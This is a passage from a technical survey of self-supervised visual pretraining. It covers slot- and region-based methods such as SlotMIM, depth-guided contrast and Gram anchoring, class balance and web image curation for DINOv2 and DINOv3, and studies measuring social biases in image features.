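| Method | COCO detection | Pascal segmentation | ADE20K segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 38.5 | 69.2 | 36.2 |
| DenseCL | 39.6 | 71.6 | 37.1 |
| DetCon | 39.8 | 70.2 | 38.1 |
| SlotCon | 41.0 | 71.6 | 39.0 |

SlotCon leads or ties on all three tests. DenseCL and DetCon lose almost all of their lead on COCO detection when the baseline is BYOL, a stronger method for whole views. BYOL scored 39.5 on that test in the CYBORGS comparison.

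SlotMIM is the method Wen and colleagues developed after finding that DINO and iBOT trained on cluttered scenes did worse at controlling robots. It adds masked image modelling to the idea behind SlotCon:

1. Make two views of a photograph and hide between 10% and 50% of the patches in the student's copy of each view.
2. Patch-level prediction: the student predicts which prototypes each hidden patch resembles, and the loss compares this with the teacher's answer for the same patch when visible. iBOT already does this.
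3. Agreement across views: find patches in the two views that cover the same part of the photograph, and train the student to assign them to the same prototypes as the teacher.
4. Use few prototypes, 512 for COCO and 1,024 for other datasets. iBOT normally uses 8,192.
5. Grouping into slots: for each prototype, combine the patch features, giving more weight to patches that resemble it. Drop any slot that isn't the best match for at least one patch.
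6. Contrast between slots: pull together slots from the two views that belong to the same prototype, and push apart slots that belong to different ones.

With 8,192 prototypes, the network can assign a couch's seams, fabric and shadow to three different ones. Cutting the number to 512 forces it to reuse each prototype more widely, so larger parts of objects tend to share one. But a small number isn't enough by itself to keep objects from being split, because the groups can still follow texture.

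The table shows what each loss contributes after training on COCO. The first score is nearest-neighbour accuracy on ImageNet. Objectness measures how well the groups fit the outlines of Pascal objects.

| Losses | ImageNet (%) | ADE20K segmentation | Objectness | Groups per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch prediction within a view | 27.7 | 45.7 | 39.3 | 20.7 |
| Agreement across views | 44.9 | 48.6 | 42.3 | 10.3 |
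| Agreement and slot contrast | 45.3 | 47.5 | 42.9 | 8.4 |
| All three | 46.2 | 49.1 | 43.9 | 9.4 |

Agreement across views makes by far the biggest difference. Adding slot contrast to it barely changes ImageNet accuracy and lowers segmentation by about a point. The complete method recovers that point, but it is hard to judge how much slots help without a version with both patch losses and no slots. Matching patches across crops may account for most of SlotMIM's gain over iBOT.

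In Wen and colleagues' comparisons with 241,000 training images, SlotMIM outperformed DINO and iBOT overall, including when the images came from COCO or from first-person video. SlotMIM kept improving at handling objects as it was trained on more first-person images. On detection and segmentation, SlotMIM trained on four million scene-rich photographs beat iBOT trained on 12 million ImageNet photographs.

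The choice of images still matters with larger training sets. The table gives success rates for two sets of robot manipulation tasks and two navigation tasks, with the robot-trained VC-1 for comparison.

| Network and training images | Kitchen (%) | Meta-World (%) | Find an object (%) | Reach a pictured place (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VC-1, 5.6 million | 58.1 | 73.3 | 55.4 | 67.9 |
| SlotMIM, 1.28 million first-person | 86.0 | 84.2 | 48.4 | 65.4 |
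| SlotMIM, 4 million scene-rich | 46.7 | 75.1 | 62.0 | 69.8 |

Training on first-person video nearly doubles success on kitchen tasks compared with training on scene-rich images, but it lowers the rate of finding objects by almost 14 points. Wen and colleagues found that SlotMIM learned finer parts from first-person video, which suits grasping, and whole objects from scenes, which suits searching. So even when a model learns the groups, the training images still need to match the task.

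### Using depth instead of outlines

Zeng and Vergauwen replace segments with distance in three-dimensional space. A model called MiDaS estimates the depth of each pixel from a single photograph. If d is the depth at horizontal position u and vertical position v, in a picture w pixels wide and h high, the approximate location in space is

$$p = \left(\frac{d\,(u-w/2)}{f},\; \frac{d\,(v-h/2)}{f},\; d\right)$$

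where f is the focal length, which they set to 900. For each position in the feature grid, the program draws six random anchor positions from the same view. The anchor closest in space becomes the positive and the other five become negatives. The program repeats this with 64 sets of anchors and adds the resulting loss to that of an existing method.

Suppose a position on a couch cushion is at the centre of the picture and 2 metres from the camera. One anchor is on the arm of the couch, 270 pixels to the right at the same depth. Another is on the wall behind, 45 pixels to the right but 4 metres from the camera. The formula gives a distance of 0.6 metres from the cushion to the arm and about 2 metres to the wall, so the arm is the better match even though it is six times as far away in the picture. Only the order of the distances matters, so the depths don't have to be in metres.

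With COCO pretraining, this raised MoCo v2 from 38.5 to 40.1 on detection and from 36.2 to 38.9 on ADE20K segmentation. SlotCon improved much less, from 41.0 to 41.3 on detection and from 39.0 to 39.9 on segmentation. SlotCon's smaller gains suggest that depth and learned grouping provide some of the same information.

A control experiment shows that depth itself matters. When every pixel is given the same depth, the method favours positions that are close together in the picture, and MoCo v2's score rose only from 36.5 to 37.0 after 200 passes. Depth estimates from the smallest MiDaS model raised it to 38.7, and those from the best one raised it to 39.4. Very accurate depth probably adds little because the feature grid has only 49 positions.

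In another comparison, depth scored 35.5 on COCO instance segmentation, compared with 35.1 for human outlines and 33.4 for MoCo v2 alone. An outline separates the couch from everything else but doesn't show what is near it, whereas depth relates every pair of positions. However, this comparison used the outlines as targets in a simple added loss, not in DetCon, so there may be better ways of using them. The depth method also relies on outside supervision, because MiDaS learned to estimate depth from images with known depths.

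### Keeping patches distinct in large models

Large models can begin with good local features and lose them later, as DINOv3's falling segmentation scores showed. Seitzer and colleagues say that patches gradually lose their connection to particular places in the picture.

Siméoni and colleagues countered it in DINOv3 with Gram anchoring, named after the Gram matrix, a table of the similarities between all pairs of patches. Late in training, they compare the current table with one from an earlier snapshot of the network, whose local features were still good. Up to a constant, the added loss is

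$$\sum_{i,j} \left(x_i^{\top}x_j - g_i^{\top}g_j\right)^2$$

where x_i is the current feature for patch i and g_i is the snapshot's feature for it, both scaled to length 1. If a couch patch and a table patch had a similarity of 0.2 in the snapshot and now have 0.7, the pair adds 0.25 to the loss. The features themselves can still change, as long as the similarities between patches stay about the same. Gram anchoring therefore preserves a structure the network had already learned, and it depends on choosing a good snapshot.

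JEM, the patch-matching method from Seitzer and colleagues, has no loss for whole views. One of its loss terms compares similarities between patches, much as Gram anchoring does, but takes its targets from several layers of the current teacher instead of an earlier snapshot. Without this term, a model with about a billion parameters began to lose the differences between its patches after 250,000 steps. Including it raised ADE20K segmentation by 2.7 points.

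Matching visible patches mattered much more than predicting hidden ones. When Seitzer and colleagues removed the loss on visible patches, the segmentation score fell from 48.1 to 28.1, but removing the loss on hidden patches lowered it only to 46.0. Agreement across views also mattered most in the SlotMIM experiment.

With seven billion parameters and the same 140 million images, JEM scored 54.4 on ADE20K segmentation and DINOv2 scored 51.9. DINOv2 was slightly more accurate on ImageNet, at 87.7% to JEM's 86.9%. At this scale, matching patches improves performance on dense tasks but slightly reduces classification accuracy.

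### Recognition and telling objects apart

Region-level methods can improve recognition too when they are trained on smaller datasets of cluttered scenes. CYBORGS scored 86.9 on Pascal classification, compared with 84.5 for BYOL, a gain about as large as in detection. It beat ORL, an earlier method that looks for matching objects in different photographs, by 2.2 points in detection but only 0.2 in classification. Wen and colleagues found that SlotMIM trained on COCO did about as well on an ImageNet linear probe as the best earlier methods trained on the same number of ImageNet photographs.

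Geusen and Konukoglu tested more directly how much recognition improves when a network has good outlines. They adapted LeJEPA to match objects instead of whole views, using COCO's human-drawn outlines. DetCon pushes apart two horses in the same photograph, although a classifier should treat them alike. Geusen and Konukoglu avoided this with two projection heads. One matches each object across views without negatives, so the two horses can stay similar. The other separates the patches of different objects within a view, which keeps the horses distinguishable. They also pasted objects into other photographs, so that two views of a horse might share only the horse.

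The table adds these parts one at a time. The last column shows whether frozen features can identify a particular object, such as a specific toy, in new poses and places.

| Training on COCO | ImageNet (%) | ADE20K segmentation | Identifying a particular object (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole views | 47.3 | 33.9 | 55.6 |
| Objects matched across views | 52.5 | 37.3 | 51.2 |
| Plus separation within a view | 55.4 | 39.9 | 56.2 |
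| Plus pasting into other photographs | 57.2 | 40.1 | 78.3 |

Matching objects improves ImageNet accuracy by five points but makes it harder to identify a particular object. Both views still show the object in its original room, so the object's features can include the room. Pasting separates the object from its room and adds 22 points, consistent with evidence that changing backgrounds makes a network rely on them less. Each row comes from a single training run, but chance is unlikely to explain the largest differences.

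Most of the improvement in recognition disappears when human outlines are replaced with FH segments, which group pixels only by low-level similarity. With FH segments, the full method scored 48.3% on ImageNet, only one point above training on whole views. Outlines from SAM, a segmentation model trained on annotated images, gave 54.2% and raised the segmentation score to 42.4, so a pretrained segmenter can replace new annotation.

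Geusen and Konukoglu also trained linear classifiers to name single objects in ADE20K scenes from the features inside each object's outline. Features from a network trained on whole COCO views gave 42.6% accuracy, SlotMIM's gave 50.3% and those from their own method gave 55.5%. This comes closer than an ImageNet probe to testing whether a network separates a sofa from its neighbours, but it isn't a clean test because a transformer's patch features can contain information from the rest of the picture, such as a television opposite the sofa.

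SlotMIM identified particular objects with only 39.2% accuracy, compared with 60.9% for the version of LeJEPA that matches whole views. Geusen and Konukoglu attribute this to SlotMIM's soft groups, which mix local and global information in each patch. Another possible cause is that its shared prototypes lead to similar representations for couches from different homes, which helps the model recognise that something is a couch but not which couch it is.

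## Class balance, curation and social content of the training images

ImageNet has roughly the same number of photographs in each of its 1,000 classes. In most other collections, a few kinds of thing are very common and thousands are rare. Researchers disagree about how much contrastive training depends on balanced classes, but the developers of DINOv2 and DINOv3 selected their web images very carefully. The selection also affects which people appear in the training images and in which settings, and so what a network may learn to associate with them.

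### Equal and unequal classes

Van Gansbeke and colleagues drew two sets of 118,000 ImageNet photographs, one with classes of equal size and one with a long-tailed class distribution, and trained MoCo v2 on each. The model trained on the long-tailed set scored 0.1 to 0.4 points higher on six of seven linear probes and 0.1 points lower on the other. On six further tests, most of them with fine-tuning, it tied or did slightly better. They conclude that balanced classes aren't essential.

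Assran, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *The Hidden Uniform Cluster Prior in Self-Supervised Learning*, argue that many self-supervised losses favour features that divide the data into groups of equal size. They call this preference the uniform cluster prior. It is easiest to see in Masked Siamese Networks (MSN), a method that sorts views into clusters and minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} H(p_n^{+}, p_n) - \lambda H(\bar{p})$$

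Here p_n and p_n⁺ are the cluster probabilities for two views of photograph n, and p̄ is the average over the batch. The cross-entropy term is low when the network confidently assigns both views to the same cluster. The entropy H(p̄) is highest when the batch is spread evenly over all the clusters, so maximizing it keeps the network from putting every photograph in one cluster.

Suppose a batch is 90% dogs and 10% cats, half the photographs are indoors, and the network has two clusters. Sorting by animal gives an entropy of 0.33, and sorting by setting gives 0.69. If both features match equally well across views, the loss is 0.37λ lower when the network sorts by setting than when it sorts by animal. With equal numbers of dogs and cats, the loss would be the same either way.

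SwAV builds in the same preference by forcing the clusters in each batch to be equal in size. Assran and colleagues also prove that when the weight on matching views is high, VICReg's loss approximates k-means, a clustering method that works best with groups of similar size. The proof applies to SimCLR only under further assumptions.

The main experiment used all of ImageNet but controlled which photographs shared a batch. Ordinary batches drew on 960 classes, while restricted batches drew on eight for SimCLR and two for VICReg and MSN. Every photograph still appeared equally often over the whole run. The table gives the change in score, in points, from ordinary to restricted batches. The last column shows results from a test of judging distance in computer-generated scenes.

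| Method | ImageNet | Species | CIFAR-100 | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | −11.2 | −8.0 | −10.2 | +0.9 |
| MSN | −17.7 | −15.1 | −13.2 | +1.9 |
| VICReg | −17.7 | −17.3 | −12.0 | +0.7 |
| data2vec | −0.8 | +0.3 | −1.6 | −1.5 |
| MAE | −0.1 | +1.4 | +2.5 | 0.0 |

MAE and data2vec, which predicts a teacher network's features for hidden patches, have no loss term that spreads out the features of a batch, and they barely change when batches are restricted. Assran and colleagues generated images from MSN's clusters and found that clusters learned from ordinary batches resembled ImageNet classes, while those learned from restricted batches were based on shape, pose or texture.

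These results don't contradict the MoCo experiment, because a restricted batch is much more extreme than a long-tailed dataset. When a batch of 1,024 photographs contains only two classes, each class supplies 512. A network that gave every photograph in a class the same output would fill only two clusters, so it has to subdivide the classes by something else, such as pose. A random batch from a long-tailed dataset still contains many classes, and MoCo's queue of negatives spans many batches. Assran and colleagues didn't test MoCo, and Van Gansbeke and colleagues didn't report separate scores for rare classes, where any harm would be most likely.

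Assran and colleagues made a closer comparison by training on iNaturalist 2018, a naturally long-tailed set of about 430,000 photographs of 8,142 species. They replaced MSN's target of equal-sized clusters with a chosen distribution of cluster sizes. Using the true species frequencies raised accuracy from 29.1% to 32.1% on species classification and from 59.4% to 60.3% on CIFAR-100. Those frequencies come from labels, which a self-supervised method wouldn't normally have. A generic power law, in which the k-th largest cluster has a size proportional to 1/k^0.25, raised species accuracy to only 30.1%.

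When used on ImageNet, the same power law cut accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 81.7% to 63.8%. Yet it is quite flat: with 1,000 clusters, the largest would be less than six times the size of the smallest. If a mismatch between the preferred and actual distributions were the whole problem, the preference for equal clusters should have done far more harm on iNaturalist than it did.

Imbalance seems to reduce performance by a few points at most for an ordinary long-tailed dataset. The composition of each batch may deserve more attention. For example, a program that fills its batches with neighbouring frames from a few videos could accidentally recreate the restricted batches.

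### Photographs of one kind of place

A dataset can also be narrow because all its pictures come from one setting. Van Gansbeke and colleagues trained MoCo v2 on 90,000 driving scenes from BDD100K to test whether monotonous pictures make poor training data. Nearly every street scene contains the same cars, lane markings and pedestrians, whereas a network can often distinguish ImageNet's birds by a beak or plumage.

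A network pretrained on driving scenes and one pretrained on ImageNet both reached an average IoU of 70.1 after fine-tuning on Cityscapes, a street-segmentation dataset. Van Gansbeke and colleagues take this as evidence that MoCo also works on specialised images.

The tie is weak evidence, because Cityscapes scores differ little between good and bad pretraining. A randomly initialized network reached 65.0, only about five points less than with pretraining of either kind. COCO and OpenImages pretraining scored 70.3 and 70.9, so all the training sets were within a point of one another. On Pascal segmentation, by contrast, random initialization scored 39.2 and ImageNet pretraining 68.9.

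The monotony of driving scenes could also cancel out the benefit expected from their resemblance to the test images. Separating these effects would require testing the driving network on other subjects, but Van Gansbeke and colleagues tested it only on Cityscapes. Matching the domain has sometimes mattered a great deal when researchers used the features without fine-tuning, as it did for the plant photographs of Moummad and colleagues.

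### Selecting images from the web

Nobody has labels for billions of web images, so the developers of large models use an existing network's features to decide which images to keep. For DINOv2's training set, LVD-142M, they used retrieval:

1. Choose seed datasets, such as ImageNet, that cover subjects people already test models on.
2. Run the seed images and a large pool of web images through a pretrained network.
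3. For each seed image, find the web images with the most similar features.
4. Keep those web images and add the seed images themselves.

If no seed dataset contains microscopes, few pictures of microscopes will pass.

Clustering needs no seed images. For DINOv3, Siméoni and colleagues started with about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts and applied a method that Huy Vo and others published in 2024:

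1. Compute DINOv2 features for every image.
2. Use k-means to form 200 million clusters, which hold about 85 images each on average.
3. Cluster the centres of those clusters into 8 million groups, then repeat with 800,000, 100,000 and 25,000.
4. Sample evenly from the top down, dividing the images wanted among the 25,000 largest groups, then among the groups inside each of them.

The clustering is repeated because k-means tends to produce groups of similar size. If selfies are very common, a single round of k-means splits them into many clusters, and sampling evenly across clusters would still return mostly selfies. Clustering the cluster centres gathers the selfie clusters into fewer groups, so selfies make up a smaller share of the sample. The procedure kept 1.689 billion images, about a tenth of the pool.

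Siméoni and colleagues mixed this set with retrieved images and with complete public datasets, including ImageNet and the Mapillary street photographs. To compare the choices, they trained a model on each kind of data for 200,000 steps, a fifth as many as in the main run.

| Training images | ImageNet, linear probe | ImageNet, nearest neighbours | ObjectNet | Species | Paris landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
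| Raw pool | 84.8 | 80.1 | 70.3 | 70.1 | 63.3 |
| Clustered | 85.4 | 79.4 | 72.3 | 81.3 | 85.2 |
| Retrieved | 86.7 | 84.0 | 70.7 | 86.0 | 82.7 |
| Mixture | 87.2 | 84.6 | 72.8 | 87.0 | 85.9 |

ObjectNet contains everyday objects in unusual positions and places, and the last test asks the model to find other photographs of the same landmark.

Clustering barely changes ImageNet scores but adds 11 points on species and 22 on landmarks, probably because the raw pool contains plenty of pictures of dogs and cars but too few of any particular beetle or church. ImageNet scores alone can therefore understate how much selecting the data helps with less common subjects.

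Balanced data might also suit DINOv3's loss, because Siméoni and colleagues replaced the original DINO's running-average adjustment with SwAV's equal-cluster constraint, to which Assran and colleagues' argument would apply. The comparison can't confirm this, because clustering changes which images the model sees as well as how often it sees each subject. The table also includes no dense tasks, so it doesn't show whether selection helps with segmentation or depth.

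### Selection and familiar benchmarks

Retrieval beats clustering by 4.7 points on species and by 4.6 on the ImageNet nearest-neighbour test, but on ObjectNet it beats the raw pool by only 0.4. This is roughly what we would expect if retrieval helps most with subjects that resemble the seed datasets.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training*, criticise DINOv2 and DINOv3 for using benchmark images as queries, and for adding benchmark training images and repeating them as many as 100 times. They warn that a model trained this way may do well on current tests but be fragile on data that look different.

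DINOv3's settings imply even more repetition. One batch in ten comes entirely from ImageNet. Over a million steps of 4,096 images each, the model draws about 410 million times from ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs, or about 320 times per photograph. It processes an average image from the clustered set about twice at most. The model uses the ImageNet training photographs without their labels, so this doesn't reveal the test answers, but an ImageNet probe is no longer a neutral measure of what the model learned from the web.

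Yang and colleagues trained Pixio, an enlarged masked autoencoder, on two billion web images with much less selection. Pictures of products and text dominated their raw collection, so they thinned it out in two ways:

1. Train a first version of Pixio on the raw images and record how badly it reconstructs each one, as a loss l.
2. Draw a random number between 0 and 1 for each image, and keep the image if l is at least as large.
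3. Remove images with little variety of colour, since pages of text can be hard to reconstruct without showing much of the world.

An image with a reconstruction loss of 0.1 has a 10% chance of being kept, and one with a loss of 0.6 has a 60% chance. A plain product photograph is usually removed because it is easy to reconstruct. The rule doesn't use benchmark images, but it favours pictures that are hard to reconstruct, which aren't necessarily rare or useful. It also doesn't directly balance subjects, and a contrastive method would need a separate autoencoder to apply it.

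Depth estimation partly tests the criticism. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned each model on computer-generated scenes and tested it on real photographs from datasets not used for depth training. The table gives relative error, so lower is better.

| Model | Driving (KITTI) | Rooms (NYUv2) | Outdoor scenes (DIODE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, largest | 0.074 | 0.046 | 0.085 |
| DINOv3, second largest | 0.081 | 0.044 | 0.081 |
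| Pixio | 0.083 | 0.041 | 0.075 |

Of the three models, Pixio is best on rooms and outdoor scenes but worst on driving. Yang and colleagues attribute the driving result to the more than one million Mapillary street photographs in DINOv2's training set. But DINOv3 also trained on Mapillary, and it is only 0.002 ahead of Pixio. When the researchers instead froze the models and trained the depth estimator on KITTI, Pixio had the lowest error.

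Pixio also differs from DINOv3 in its training task and architecture, so its results can't show which way of selecting images is better. The criticism is reasonable, but the mixture in DINOv3's comparison scored best on all five tests, including ObjectNet, so there is little evidence yet that favouring benchmarks makes a model worse elsewhere. A convincing test would train one model on each selection and compare them on subjects absent from every seed dataset.

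### Associations with groups of people

A network that learns which objects appear together can also learn which people appear in which settings. Steed and Caliskan (2020), in *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*, measured this by adapting the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair concepts such as "male" and "career". The image version uses similarity between features instead of reaction time. For a picture w and two sets of pictures A and B, such as careers and families, it computes

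$$s(w) = \operatorname{mean}_{a \in A} \cos(w, a) - \operatorname{mean}_{b \in B} \cos(w, b)$$

The effect size compares two groups X and Y, such as men and women:

$$d = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x \in X}\, s(x) - \operatorname{mean}_{y \in Y}\, s(y)}{\operatorname{std}_{w \in X \cup Y}\, s(w)}$$

If photographs of men have an average association score of 0.05, photographs of women average 0.01 and the standard deviation is 0.05, the effect size d is (0.05 − 0.01) / 0.05 = 0.8, which is large by convention. To judge whether chance could explain a result, Steed and Caliskan shuffled the pictures between the two groups and counted how often the association was stronger than with the original groups.

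They tested SimCLRv2, a larger successor to SimCLR, and iGPT, which learns by predicting the next pixel. Both models had trained on ImageNet without labels. In eight of 15 tests, at least one of the models showed a significant association. Seven are below, including a harmless one about flowers that served as a check on the method.

| Association tested | Pictures per group | SimCLRv2 | iGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
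| Flowers pleasant, insects unpleasant | 35 | 1.69 | 0.34 |
| White people with tools, Black people with weapons | 6 | 1.38 | 0.86 |
| Other people pleasant, Arab-Muslims unpleasant | 10 | 1.06 | 0.86 |
| Men with careers, women with families | 40 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Men with science, women with liberal arts | 40 | −0.10 | 0.44 |
| Light skin pleasant, dark skin unpleasant | 7 | −0.19 | 1.26 |
| Thin people pleasant, fat people unpleasant | 10 | −0.30 | 1.67 |

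SimCLRv2's positive scores here are all significant at the 1% level, but several of iGPT's are significant only at the 10% level. In the general test of whether the models associate Black and white people with pleasant or unpleasant pictures, both scores were in the opposite direction and neither was significant. That test used six photographs per group, so it could easily miss a real association. The weapons test was equally small, and its result could depend heavily on which photographs were used.

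Steed and Caliskan suspect that the models learn from how web images portray people. They cite an earlier finding that photographs in OpenImages more often show women in a home or hotel and men in industrial or construction scenes. Matching crops could teach a model to link men with offices, just as it links forks with plates. But iGPT shows some of the same associations without matching crops, so they can't come only from crop matching. Retraining a model on altered images would show whether the portrayals are the cause, but the researchers did not do this.

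*A study on the distribution of social biases in self-supervised learning visual models* (Sirotkin, Carballeira and Escudero-Viñolo, 2022) extended the test to 11 self-supervised networks, all ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet, and ran 39 association tests on each. At the 1% significance level, the contrastive networks showed 8 to 12 associations, a network trained by clustering showed two, and one trained to predict rotations showed none. More accurate networks didn't consistently show more associations. The researchers suggest that a contrastive loss strengthens chance resemblances between pictures.

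The most important finding of Sirotkin and colleagues, though, is that the test also detects many associations in a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. They took 13 of these associations and randomly rearranged the pixels in the pictures of the two groups, which destroys everything except the mix of pixel values. Eleven of the associations remained. Pictures chosen to represent pleasant things tend to be brighter, as do photographs of people with light skin, so a network can link them by brightness alone.

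A single large effect size is therefore poor evidence that a network has learned a stereotype. The difference between kinds of training is stronger evidence, because all the networks were tested on the same pictures. Contrastive training also deliberately varies brightness, which should weaken brightness as a cue.

There seems to be no published association test of DINOv2 or DINOv3 on their own. The closest study is *When Pointing Becomes Profiling* (Azizi, Razmara and colleagues, 2026), which tests SteerViT. SteerViT adds about 23 million trainable parameters to a frozen DINOv2 so that a user can type a phrase and get a heatmap of the matching part of an image. The researchers showed the model grids of four people and recorded whom it selected.

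In grids of two men and two women, "the person" matched a woman only 15.4% of the time. Among four women who differed only in perceived race, "the man" matched the Black woman 75.6% of the time, compared with 25% for an even split. Words for criminals matched the Black person in a grid 9.2 percentage points more often than words for occupations did.

With the added layers switched off, the heatmap selected a woman about 55% of the time and the Black woman 21.6% of the time, both close to an even share. Azizi and colleagues conclude that the added layers introduce the bias. In the captions used to train those layers, neutral words such as "person" referred to a man 63% of the time.

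With the added layers off, the heatmap no longer depends on the phrase, so this result shows only that the backbone doesn't draw more attention to one group. It can't show whether DINOv2's features link Black people with crime or men with offices. DINOv2 does encode perceived race and gender, and the version of SteerViT built on it showed stronger race effects than versions built on other backbones, including a masked autoencoder. But another version built on a DINOv2 of the same size, with different training data for the added layers, showed weaker effects, so it is unclear how much the backbone contributes to them.

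For models trained on captioned images, *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) links such associations to the choice of training data. Selecting images for visual variety won't necessarily remove them. Sampling evenly across 25,000 visual groups can give a training set fewer selfies and more beetles, but if most photographs in an office group show men, a sample from that group will mostly show men too.
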